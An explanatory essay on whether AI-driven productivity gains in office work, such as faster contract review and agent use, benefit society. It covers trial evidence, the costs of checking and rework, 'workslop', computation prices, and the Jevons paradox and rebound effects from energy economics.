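# Does AI-driven productivity in office work benefit society? The Jevons paradox and white-collar labour

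## How faster office work could benefit society

Office work, or white-collar work, is paid work that mostly produces information, such as documents, calculations, decisions and messages. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images in response to instructions, has sped up many office tasks since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. People disagree about whether the time saved will lead to free time, job losses or more work, and about how much any additional work would benefit people outside the office. The debate draws on two older ideas: the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it, and the claim that much office work is useless to begin with.

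### One firm, four outcomes

Suppose a firm of ten people reviews contracts before its clients sign them. Each person works 36 hours a week and a review takes three hours, so the firm reviews 120 contracts a week. Three hours is close to the 3.1-hour average in LegalOn's *The 2026 State of AI for In-House Legal*, a survey of 452 legal staff by a company that sells contract-review software. If the firm adopts AI and a review then takes an hour and a half, the same 120 contracts need 180 hours instead of 360, and the firm can use the other 180 in four ways.

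| Outcome | Staff | Weekly hours each | Contracts per week | Human hours per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 36 | 120 | 3 |
| Shorter hours | 10 | 18 | 120 | 1.5 |
| Fewer staff | 5 | 36 | 120 | 1.5 |
| More contracts | 10 | 36 | 240 | 1.5 |
| More work on each contract | 10 | 36 | 120 | 3 |

Real firms would mix these options, and who gains depends heavily on the mix. Shorter hours give the staff half a week of leisure, but they also halve their income if the firm pays by the hour instead of keeping weekly pay the same. If the firm cuts staff, the gain goes to the owners as profit or to the clients as lower fees, and five people have to look for other work.

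Faster office work may let legal teams take on more contracts. Law360's *AI-Powered Legal Ops Is Starting To Pay Off On Deals* cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which one legal team went from between 100 and 200 contracts a year to 1,000. Deloitte surveyed only organisations that had already automated part of this work, and one team's result does not show the average effect. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on automation and expertise, describes how lawyers could also do more work on each contract, since those who no longer have to review documents can give more care to what remains. If a contract is only as good as its weakest clause, that care may be worth more than the time saved.

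It seems plausible that AI could halve the time some legal tasks take. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students did six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. Productivity rose by 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six, and a gain of 100 per cent at equal quality means the work takes half the time. The participants were students and the tools dated from 2024, so the result is a rough guide to a working firm in 2026, where gains could be larger or smaller. The design of the tool matters too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting the relevant passages of a complaint cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time.

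Productivity here means output per hour of human work. In the contract firm, it doubles from one to two contracts every three hours if the firm shortens hours, cuts staff or takes on more contracts. If the firm instead spends the saved time on each contract, the number of contracts per hour doesn't change. Clients may get a much better review, but a manager who counts contracts will see no gain.

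### Tasks, jobs and the two kinds of AI

The firm could use AI in two ways. An AI assistant answers questions or drafts text on request. For example, a reviewer pastes in a clause and asks whether the limit on liability is unusual. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by itself. The reviewer gives it forty contracts and the firm's list of acceptable terms, and gets back forty marked-up documents with proposed amendments. The reviewer works through the whole task with an assistant, but only gives the instructions and checks the result with an agent.

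A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person is paid to do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* illustrates the difference with radiologists, who detect abnormalities on scans but also check them against the patient's history, judge how urgent they are, tell other people about them and sign the report. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. Software has since become common in medical imaging, but radiologists are now in short supply.

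The table above assumed that the ten reviewers do nothing but review. Suppose instead that reviewing fills half of their week and that they spend the rest on the phone with clients, negotiating with the other side and training juniors. Halving the review time then frees a quarter of their week. People often forget to account for a task's share of working time when they move from "AI does this task twice as fast" to a forecast about the occupation.

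AI complements workers when it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does their work instead. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, compares accountants with bookkeepers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5 per cent through 2034, and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6 per cent. Garicano argues that software can take over all the recording of transactions, whereas an accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and bears the legal risk. Both figures are projections, so they cannot prove his explanation. Still, the same split could easily occur at the contract firm. An agent that does the first reading would make a senior negotiator more valuable and leave a junior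 who did only first readings with little to offer.

### From saved time to social value

A faster review can benefit society through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Saving time on a task can lower the cost of the output, which can change demand, then jobs and hours, and finally the value people receive.

The net time saved by AI is what remains after subtracting the time a reviewer spends instructing it and checking and correcting its work. If a reviewer's time costs the firm $100 an hour and the net saving cuts the labour cost of each contract from $300 to $150, the firm gets that reduction only if it uses the freed hours or stops paying for them. A reviewer who finishes at two but stays at the desk until five costs as much as before, though the reviewer may benefit from an easier afternoon in a way the firm's accounts don't record. The firm must also pay for the software, and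 it may keep its prices unchanged and take the difference as profit, which would give clients no reason to order more.

If the price does fall, how much more buyers order depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose the firm charges $300 a review, sells 120 a week and cuts its price by 10 per cent, to $270. If orders rise by 5 per cent, to 126, ε is 0.5 and clients' weekly spending on reviews falls from $36,000 to $34,020. If orders rise by 20 per cent, to 144, ε is 2 and weekly spending rises to $38,880. Economists call demand elastic when ε is above 1.

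The value of ε for contract reviews is hard to guess without data. A manufacturer with two hundred suppliers will not sign twice as many supply contracts because checking them has become cheap. However, many shopkeepers and tenants sign contracts that no lawyer has read, and some of them would pay $150 for a review but not $300.

More demand doesn't necessarily mean more jobs either. Since each review takes half the labour, orders have to double to keep ten people busy for the same hours. If an AI agent handles the additional contracts from start to finish and a person briefly checks a sample, orders could rise tenfold without the firm hiring anyone.

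The last link runs from work done to value for people, and here private and social value can differ. Private value goes to the parties to a transaction, in this case the firm and its client. Social value also includes gains and losses to everyone else. Suppose the reviewer finds a clause that lets a supplier raise its prices, and the client gets the supplier to remove it. The client gains roughly what the supplier loses, so the review was well worth its fee to the client but added little or no social value. If the reviewer instead finds an ambiguous delivery date that would have led to a court case between the two companies, both gain, although only the client paid for the review.

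The social value of faster office work can also far exceed its private value. The main trial in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tested a tool for checking debt-collection cases in which a court may rule against a debtor who has not responded. Reviewers with the tool were faster and more accurate. The court saves time, but the debtor, who did not buy the tool, may gain the most when a reviewer spots a defective claim.

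Whether AI creates jobs is therefore a separate question from whether it benefits society, which depends on what people end up with. Either can happen without the other. If two companies in a dispute each order twice as many reviews to outmanoeuvre the other, reviewers get more work, but the companies still divide the same sum of money. Conversely, the contract firm might lay off five people while cheap reviews save thousands of small businesses from bad leases. Society could then come out well ahead, even after subtracting the lost wages, but the five would still be worse off unless someone compensated them. A reviewer's hours are part of the cost of a review. They earn the reviewer a wage but benefit others only through what they produce.

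### How widely offices use AI in 2026

In a national survey, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 45 per cent of American workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their job by May 2026. They call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use it, but no task is done with AI by more than 70 per cent of the people who do it. Daily use is less common. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16 per cent of US employees used AI daily in August 2026. The share was 44 per cent in technology, 29 per cent in finance and 24 per cent in professional services, which includes law firms.

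Surveys of businesses give much lower figures than these because they count firms rather than workers, and most firms are small. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the answers up to early October, charted by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, about 41 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees said yes, against 23 per cent of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that around the turn of the year 18 per cent of firms in the same survey used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. All of these figures are American. Elsewhere, the share of the population using AI ranges from more than half in some countries to probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues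 (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

Bick and colleagues calculate the economy-wide productivity gain from AI by adding up ω × a × g over all tasks, where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of the people doing it who use AI, and g is the proportional gain in productivity when they do. A task that makes up 10 per cent of all work, for which half the workers use AI and double their output, adds 0.10 × 0.5 × 1, or 5 per cent. Bick and colleagues call their model deliberately stylised. It values every additional unit of output as highly as the existing ones, which matters a good deal here, because it treats the contract firm's 240th review of the week as worth as much as the first. The formula therefore covers only the first steps from AI use to social benefit and assumes the rest.

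In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4 per cent on average, output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent. They therefore expected roughly half of the productivity gain to come from higher output and half from fewer staff. Employees expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5 per cent over the same period.

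Workers report that AI saves them time. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey programme as Bick and colleagues, reports that AI assisted 6.3 per cent of all work hours and saved 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, that is a little under an hour in a forty-hour week. The figures imply that the assisted work would have taken 8.5 per cent of hours without AI, so AI cut the time it took by about a quarter, well short of the half saved at the contract firm. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the survey asks users to estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, which leaves out any time colleagues spend correcting the results.

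## What an AI agent saves after checking and rework

When a worker gives a task to an AI agent, the net saving is

net saving = M − (I + C + f × R)

where M is the time the task takes by hand, I is the time it takes to instruct the agent, C is the time it takes to check the result, f is the share of results that fail the check, and R is the time it takes to repair a failure. All of these are human time. The agent's own running time doesn't count unless someone sits and waits for it.

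### A worked example

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, instructing the agent takes 5 minutes and checking its work takes 15. One result in five fails, and the worker then redoes the task from scratch. Redoing failed tasks adds an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes per task, so the average human time is 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes and the agent saves 28. Four in five tasks take 20 minutes, but the fifth takes 80, which is 20 minutes longer than doing it by hand.

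The agent saves no time when two thirds of its results fail, because redoing them adds an average of 40 minutes per task and brings the total back to 60. In general, the agent stops saving time when f reaches (M − I − C) / R. If the worker could fix a bad result in 15 minutes instead of starting again, the agent would save time even if every result needed fixing.

The time saved also depends on the length of the task. If instructing and checking still take 20 minutes, delegating a task that takes 20 minutes by hand saves no time, even if the agent never fails. Delegating a four-hour task would save 172 minutes at the failure rate used above, although long tasks probably take longer to check and fail more often.

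So far the example counts only the worker's own time. If a colleague spends 10 extra minutes on the result, perhaps because the report is longer or a passage makes no sense, the worker still saves 28 minutes but the firm saves only 18.

### From one task to a whole day

Saving 28 minutes on a 60-minute task cuts the time by 47 per cent. If tasks like this one fill 40 per cent of an eight-hour day and the worker delegates them all, the worker saves about an hour and a half, or 19 per cent of the day. Even an agent that needed no instruction or checking could save at most 40 per cent of the day.

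If p is the share of the old working day that the agent speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes, productivity over the whole day rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − p + p/s). Here p is 0.4 and s is 60/32, so the worker can produce about 23 per cent more in the same hours.

Measuring the share of working time spent on tasks the agent speeds up after the agent arrives, instead of before, can overstate the gain. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at four times the old speed, and four hours on other things. The day's output would once have taken 16 hours of coding and four of other work, so the researcher is 2.5 times as productive. If the researcher instead used to code for four hours and now finishes the same code in one, the working day shrinks from eight hours to five, and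 the gain is only 1.6 times. The first researcher writes four times as much code as before, so 2.5 is the right number only if the additional code is worth as much as the original.

### What the trials found

According to Bengio and colleagues, generative AI usually raised productivity by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. Most of that evidence dates from before agents could do much by themselves.

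Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, criticised the earlier trials on programming. Laboratory trials tended to use small, self-contained tasks, such as writing a very basic web server in a trial that reported a 56 per cent speed-up. Trials in real companies counted lines of code or changes submitted, and both can rise without anyone getting more done, for example if AI writes longer code that does the same thing.

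To avoid these problems, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers to do real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and early-2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude.

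Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, forecasting cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The formula for net saving helps explain the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If 56 per cent of whole results failed in the worked example, the saving would fall from 28 minutes to 6, although a suggestion is smaller than a task, so the two rates are not equivalent. The developers also knew their projects extremely well. Experts need little time to do a familiar task by hand, so there is less time to save, and they may need a long time to explain to an AI what they know from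 years of experience. The slowdown was larger on the tasks that the developers knew best.

This result is probably out of date. Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that better tools might soon speed up the same developers, and METR began a second trial that August to find out (METR, 2026). It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone cannot rule out that AI made no difference.

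METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they held back some tasks in case the coin flip made them work without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers, and had trouble measuring time when people worked on something else while an agent ran. It calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

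So the best-designed trials of agents on real work are becoming hard to run, and they lag behind the tools. The alternative is to ask people, as METR (2026) did in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents reported a median speedup of three times on tasks done with AI, but a median gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a day, even if it matters little to the project.

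Even the lower figures could be too high. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two of its questions about value. It found public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

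Neither the trials nor the survey covers ordinary office work very well, since most participants write software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models on tasks from its own office. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The staff graded the results by the standards they expect of each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. After newer versions of both came out, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested yet met the standard for an employee.

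A score of 65 per cent means that the typical result is incomplete, not that 35 per cent of results fail, so the saving depends on R, the repair time. A draft that lacks a third of what it needs might take ten minutes or a whole afternoon to finish, and the afternoon is likelier if the analysis is missing. Agents can save employees time without meeting their standard, as long as employees can check and finish the work more quickly than doing the whole task themselves.

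### Many agents and one reviewer

People using an assistant usually wait for the answer, but people using agents can start several at once and do something else while they run. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output, and METR divided this by the time the staff member had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5.

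METR treats these ratios as soft upper limits on the true gain because the AI model's estimates were usually higher than those of the staff and some of the work was optional. For one staff member whose work METR checked in detail, tasks that the person would have skipped without AI made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time. Data from seven people at one organisation also can't show whether running more agents makes people faster or whether people who are good at using agents run more of them.

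Running more agents does not reduce the human time each task takes. In the worked example, each delegated task needs 32 minutes of a person's attention, so a worker who does nothing else can complete 15 tasks in an eight-hour day, compared with eight by hand. The worker would spend an hour and a quarter instructing the agents, three and three quarter hours checking their work, and three hours redoing the three tasks that failed. Ten agents could do their share of the work sooner than two could, but the worker would still complete only 15 tasks a day.

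For the same reason, faster agents save less human time than one might expect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a computer-use test and took about 40 minutes per task, while its previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. If the scores were success rates for the 60-minute task above, the higher score would save the worker about four minutes of rework per task. The agent would also finish about 35 minutes sooner, but that would matter only to someone waiting for the result.

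If agents produce more than people can check, the firm has to let work queue up or check less of it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple model of the second option:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)

where m is the share of checking that software can do mechanically, such as testing whether the figures in a table add up. V is the human time available for checking, κ is the time that a person needs per item, and G is the number of items. The share cannot go above 1. If software can do 20 per cent of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If agents then double the number of items and nobody hires more reviewers, it falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. If software can do all of the checking, the share stays at 1 however many items there are. This may be part of why agents have done so well at programming,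 where automated tests can catch many mistakes, whereas no test can tell whether a memo gives good advice.

The model describes how much work gets checked, but not how many errors get through. Reviewers who run short of time can check each item less carefully instead of checking fewer items. Gan looked at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where the number of reviews per paper has stayed at about four since 2021 as submissions have grown. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Other things could explain this, but a firm that only counts completed reviews would not notice such a change.

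Firms can use AI to check the work of AI, but Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, argues that what matters is the total cost of a usable check, not only the price of running a model. Someone still has to choose the criteria, assemble the evidence and deal with the cases that the checker flags. Using several AI checkers may also add less than expected, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hill cites a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. AI checks may still be well worth having when they are cheap, but a firm that treats nine agreeing models as nine independent opinions will be too confident in the result.

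### Workslop and who pays for it

A worker can also pass the result on without checking it. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), an article in the Harvard Business Review, popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to interpret it, correct it or redo it.

Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reports that 40 per cent of 1,150 full-time American desk workers surveyed online in August and September 2025 said they had received workslop in the past month. Dealing with each instance took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes, and the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each person affected. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* extends this to about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people ($186 × 12 months × 4,000 affected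 workers).

These numbers may be unreliable because respondents estimated their own time, which the developers in METR's 2025 trial did badly. They also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and Axios points out that people wrote bad memos before they had it. BetterUp, which ran the survey with the Stanford Social Media Lab, sells coaching, and its summary of the findings ends by recommending its own platform. The share of people who admit to sending workslop is also unclear. BetterUp gives 53 per cent and Axios gives 18 per cent of those who use AI at work, though the two figures may rest on different questions.

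The $9 million is also a gross cost, because it doesn't subtract the time that senders saved. BetterUp calls it a minimum because it leaves out damage to trust between colleagues. Whether the firm gains or loses depends on both the costs and the time saved. The table below applies the survey's 1 hour and 56 minutes to the earlier 60-minute task. It assumes that a 15-minute check catches every failure, and that each failure the sender doesn't catch takes up 116 minutes of the recipient's time.

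| Share of results that fail | Firm's saving if the sender checks | Firm's saving if the sender doesn't check | Sender's own saving without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 28 minutes | 32 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 40 per cent | 16 minutes | 9 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 50 per cent | 10 minutes | −3 minutes | 55 minutes |

If failures are rare, the firm does slightly better when nobody checks, because checking everything takes more time than fixing the occasional failure. Checking becomes worthwhile when more than about 27 per cent of results fail. In every row, the sender saves the most time by not checking, even in the row where the firm would be better off without the agent. Only the recipient has to deal with the failures, so the sender has little reason to care how often they happen unless the recipient complains or the sender's reputation suffers. The survey suggests that reputation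 does suffer, since about half of the respondents thought less of the sender's ability and reliability.

The table also assumes that the recipient notices the problem. Fahn and Li, of the University of Hong Kong, point out that length, polish and coherence used to be rough signs of effort, so weak work was often easy to spot. AI can make any document look polished, so readers must now check the substance of good work too. That raises C for every recipient, even when the document contains no mistakes. And a mistake that nobody notices can do much more harm than two hours of lost time if someone acts on it.

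### The price of computation against the price of labour

The formula leaves out what the firm pays for the agent. The net saving is the wage multiplied by the time saved, minus the price of the agent's run. If the worker costs the firm $100 an hour, as the contract reviewer did, the 28 minutes saved are worth $46.67. If the run costs $5, the firm saves $41.67. The remaining 32 minutes of human work cost $53.33, over ten times the price of the run.

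Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could answer 75 per cent of the questions on a test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents each, and less than 18 months later another could do the same for 0.04 cents. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that this cost has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Office work differs a lot from these tests, so the price of a finished contract review may fall at a different rate.

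A 13-fold fall in the price of computation would cut the cost of the $5 run to 38 cents and save the firm another $4.62 per task. Cutting the checking time from 15 minutes to 10 would save $8.33. Computation is already a small part of the cost at this wage, so the firm gains less from making it cheaper than from making the output easier to check. The fall in price matters far more where wages are low. If the worker costs $10 an hour, the 28 minutes saved are worth only $4.67 and the firm loses 33 cents on each $5 run, but a year later, after the price has fallen, it would gain $4.29.

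Cheaper computation doesn't always mean lower bills, because firms can buy better performance instead. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has dropped sharply, while the cost of running benchmarks on leading models has stayed flat or risen, because the models are larger and reason more before they answer. If a stronger model halved the failure rate in the worked example to 10 per cent, it would save six minutes per task. A firm paying workers $100 an hour could then justify spending up to $10 more on each run, but a firm paying $10 an hour could justify only $1 more. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available.

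## The Jevons paradox and the rebound effect

Firms that respond to cheaper computation by buying more of it fit a pattern that economists first described for coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons worried that the coal behind Britain's industrial lead would become scarce and expensive. Many people expected more efficient engines and furnaces to solve the problem, and Jevons cites Waterston's 1846 encyclopaedia of commerce as an example. Jevons argued that efficiency would instead make Britain burn more coal.

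### Jevons's argument about coal

Jevons starts from the fact that the coal an industry uses equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls, buyers order more, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Even if this doesn't happen in the iron trade, cheaper iron helps other industries grow, and they burn coal too.

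Jevons limited this claim to industry. Households used about a third of the coal, and he thought that if they burned less, most of what they saved would remain for later generations.

Jevons compares engines by how many pounds of water they could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The average was 5.59 million for the old engines of 1769 and 54 million for engines in Cornwall in 1859. Jevons calls this at least a tenfold gain, but he warns that the later figure may refer to 112 pounds of coal, which would make the gain about sevenfold. Either way, better engines made new uses profitable. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, and Jevons writes that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high".

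Jevons's best figures on total coal use come from Scottish ironworks, which began to blow hot air into their furnaces instead of cold. This cut the coal needed for a ton of pig iron from seven tons to about two. Output grew from 37,500 tons in 1830 to 1,160,000 tons in 1863, so coal use rose 8.8-fold, from 262,500 tons to 2,320,000.

That doesn't prove that the hot blast caused the increase. Output had already grown from 20,000 to 37,500 tons during the 1820s. If it had kept growing at that rate without the hot blast, the ironworks would have burned about 2.1 million tons of coal in 1863, nearly as much as they did. Growth might well have slowed without cheaper iron, but we can't determine that by comparing coal use before and after. Claims about AI have the same problem when they rest only on a rise in total use.

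Jevons borrowed his principle partly from an argument about labour. He writes that new machinery puts labourers out of work for a moment, but that demand for the cheaper products eventually creates more employment than before. His example is seamstresses, who he says often earned higher wages because of the sewing machine, though he gives no figures.

Jevons's forecast for coal proved wrong. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* explains that he equated industrial energy with coal and did not foresee the rise of oil and hydroelectric power. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the forecast "overstrained and exaggerated". Jevons's argument about efficiency can still be right, because it concerns how people respond to a cheaper resource, not how long the resource will last.

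### Rebound and backfire

Economists now treat the paradox as the extreme case of a rebound effect, which they measure as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Suppose a factory burns 100 tons of coal a week and buys equipment that should save 50. If it saves only 30, the rebound is 40 per cent. If the factory expands and burns 110 tons, the actual saving is −10 tons and the rebound is 120 per cent. Economists call a rebound above 100 per cent backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

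Direct rebound occurs when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper. *An assessment of the evidence for economy-wide energy savings*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, gives the example of a driver who buys a fuel-efficient car and then drives further and more often. Indirect rebound occurs when people spend the savings on something else that uses energy. For example, a family might insulate its loft and put the money saved towards an overseas holiday.

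Economy-wide rebound is the net result of these responses and changes in prices and production elsewhere. For example, if many drivers buy efficient cars, petrol may become cheaper, leading other people to burn more. Sorrell (2011), in *Chasing our tails*, describes a further effect among producers, in which more efficient steelmaking can lead to cheaper steel, and cheaper steel to cheaper cars.

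### When total use rises

Suppose a company burns 100 tons of coal a week, at £1 a ton, to pump 100 million gallons of water. Each million gallons takes a ton of coal and costs £1, if we ignore all costs except coal. New engines then double the efficiency, so a million gallons takes half a ton and costs £0.50. The company passes the saving on to its customers, and the price of coal stays the same.

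If customers wanted no more water than before, the company would burn 50 tons. To burn more than the original 100, it has to sell more than twice as much water at half the price. Whether it sells that much depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε.

| ε | Water pumped (million gallons) | Coal burned (tons) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 per cent |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 41 per cent |
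| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 per cent |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 300 per cent |

In general, if efficiency rises by a factor of k, the price of the service falls to 1/k of what it was. If ε stays constant, customers buy k^ε times as much of the service. Each unit takes 1/k as much coal, so total coal use changes by a factor of k^ε / k, or k^(ε − 1). Coal use therefore rises only if ε is greater than 1.

This result depends on coal being the only cost. If coal made up 40 per cent of the cost of pumping, with wages and machinery making up the rest, doubling the efficiency would cut the price by only 20 per cent. For coal use to return to 100 tons, customers would have to double their purchases in response to that smaller cut, which requires an ε of about 3.1.

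The size of the rebound depends partly on how much of a product's cost the saved input makes up. Energy is a small part of the price of many goods, so even a large energy saving barely changes their price. Pay is probably most of the cost of a contract review, so halving the labour could cut the price a lot. Demand for office labour could therefore rebound more than energy use does, provided that customers want more of the output at the lower price.

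### How often energy savings backfire

Sorrell (2009) reviewed the arguments for backfire in *Jevons' Paradox revisited* and judged the evidence "far from conclusive", though he thought economy-wide rebound was larger than economists usually assumed. Later estimates are mostly consistent with his view.

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. The average rebound was 58 per cent in the 21 studies that used models to simulate how markets across an economy adjust to one another, and 71 per cent in the other 12, which used a variety of methods. Six of the 33 found a rebound of 100 per cent or more, according to *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* (Brockway and Sorrell, 2021). In the typical study, efficiency saved energy, but less than half as much as a simple calculation would suggest.

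Two of the modelling studies show how much demand matters. Both looked at a 5 per cent improvement in energy efficiency in every producing sector, one for the UK and one for Scotland. The rebound in electricity use was 27 per cent for the UK and 131 per cent for Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, and in the model those sales respond strongly to price.

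The estimates also depend heavily on method. Brockway and some of the same colleagues had earlier estimated China's rebound at 208 per cent with one method and 77 per cent with another. DESNZ's *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a report for Britain's energy department, reviewed 17 studies of industry and found estimates from 1 per cent to over 200 per cent. Most of the variation came from how researchers modelled the economy.

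Studies of consumers, which leave out effects on the wider economy, give lower figures. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,118 estimates for households and finds an average rebound of 41 to 52 per cent. *The Rebound Effect in Road Transport*, an OECD working paper, gives a direct rebound for driving of about 12 per cent in the short run and 32 per cent in the long run. Even when fuel is cheap, people have a limited number of places to go and limited time to drive.

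Some researchers think that backfire gets too much attention. ECIU's *Bouncebackability* quotes a review by researchers at Yale and elsewhere, which concluded that the literature does not support claims that rebound reverses efficiency gains. That may go a little too far, because some studies in the 2021 review found backfire, including one that estimated a rebound of 102 per cent for the United States from 1960 to 2011. Still, a prediction of backfire needs evidence about the demand for what the resource produces.

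### Ideas that resemble the paradox

Induced traffic is the effect most similar to a rebound. When a city widens a congested road, journeys get quicker, so more people drive and the road may fill up again. The city has added capacity, whereas in the Jevons paradox each unit of the service takes less of the resource. If the contract firm hired more reviewers and clients sent more contracts because the wait was shorter, that would resemble induced traffic, but it would be a rebound if clients sent more because each review took less time.

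Parkinson's law, named after the historian C. Northcote Parkinson, holds that work expands to fill the time available. A reviewer who could finish a contract in an hour and a half may take three if nobody needs it until the evening. The hours stay the same without any client ordering more work, whereas the Jevons paradox requires someone to want more output at the lower price.

Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, is the rise in the relative cost of work that does not become more efficient. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but it has to pay them enough to keep them from leaving for industries where higher productivity has raised wages. Live music therefore becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The rebound effect and cost disease could both occur in law if contract reviews became cheap and popular while courtroom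 hearings, which still take a lawyer's whole day, became relatively more expensive.

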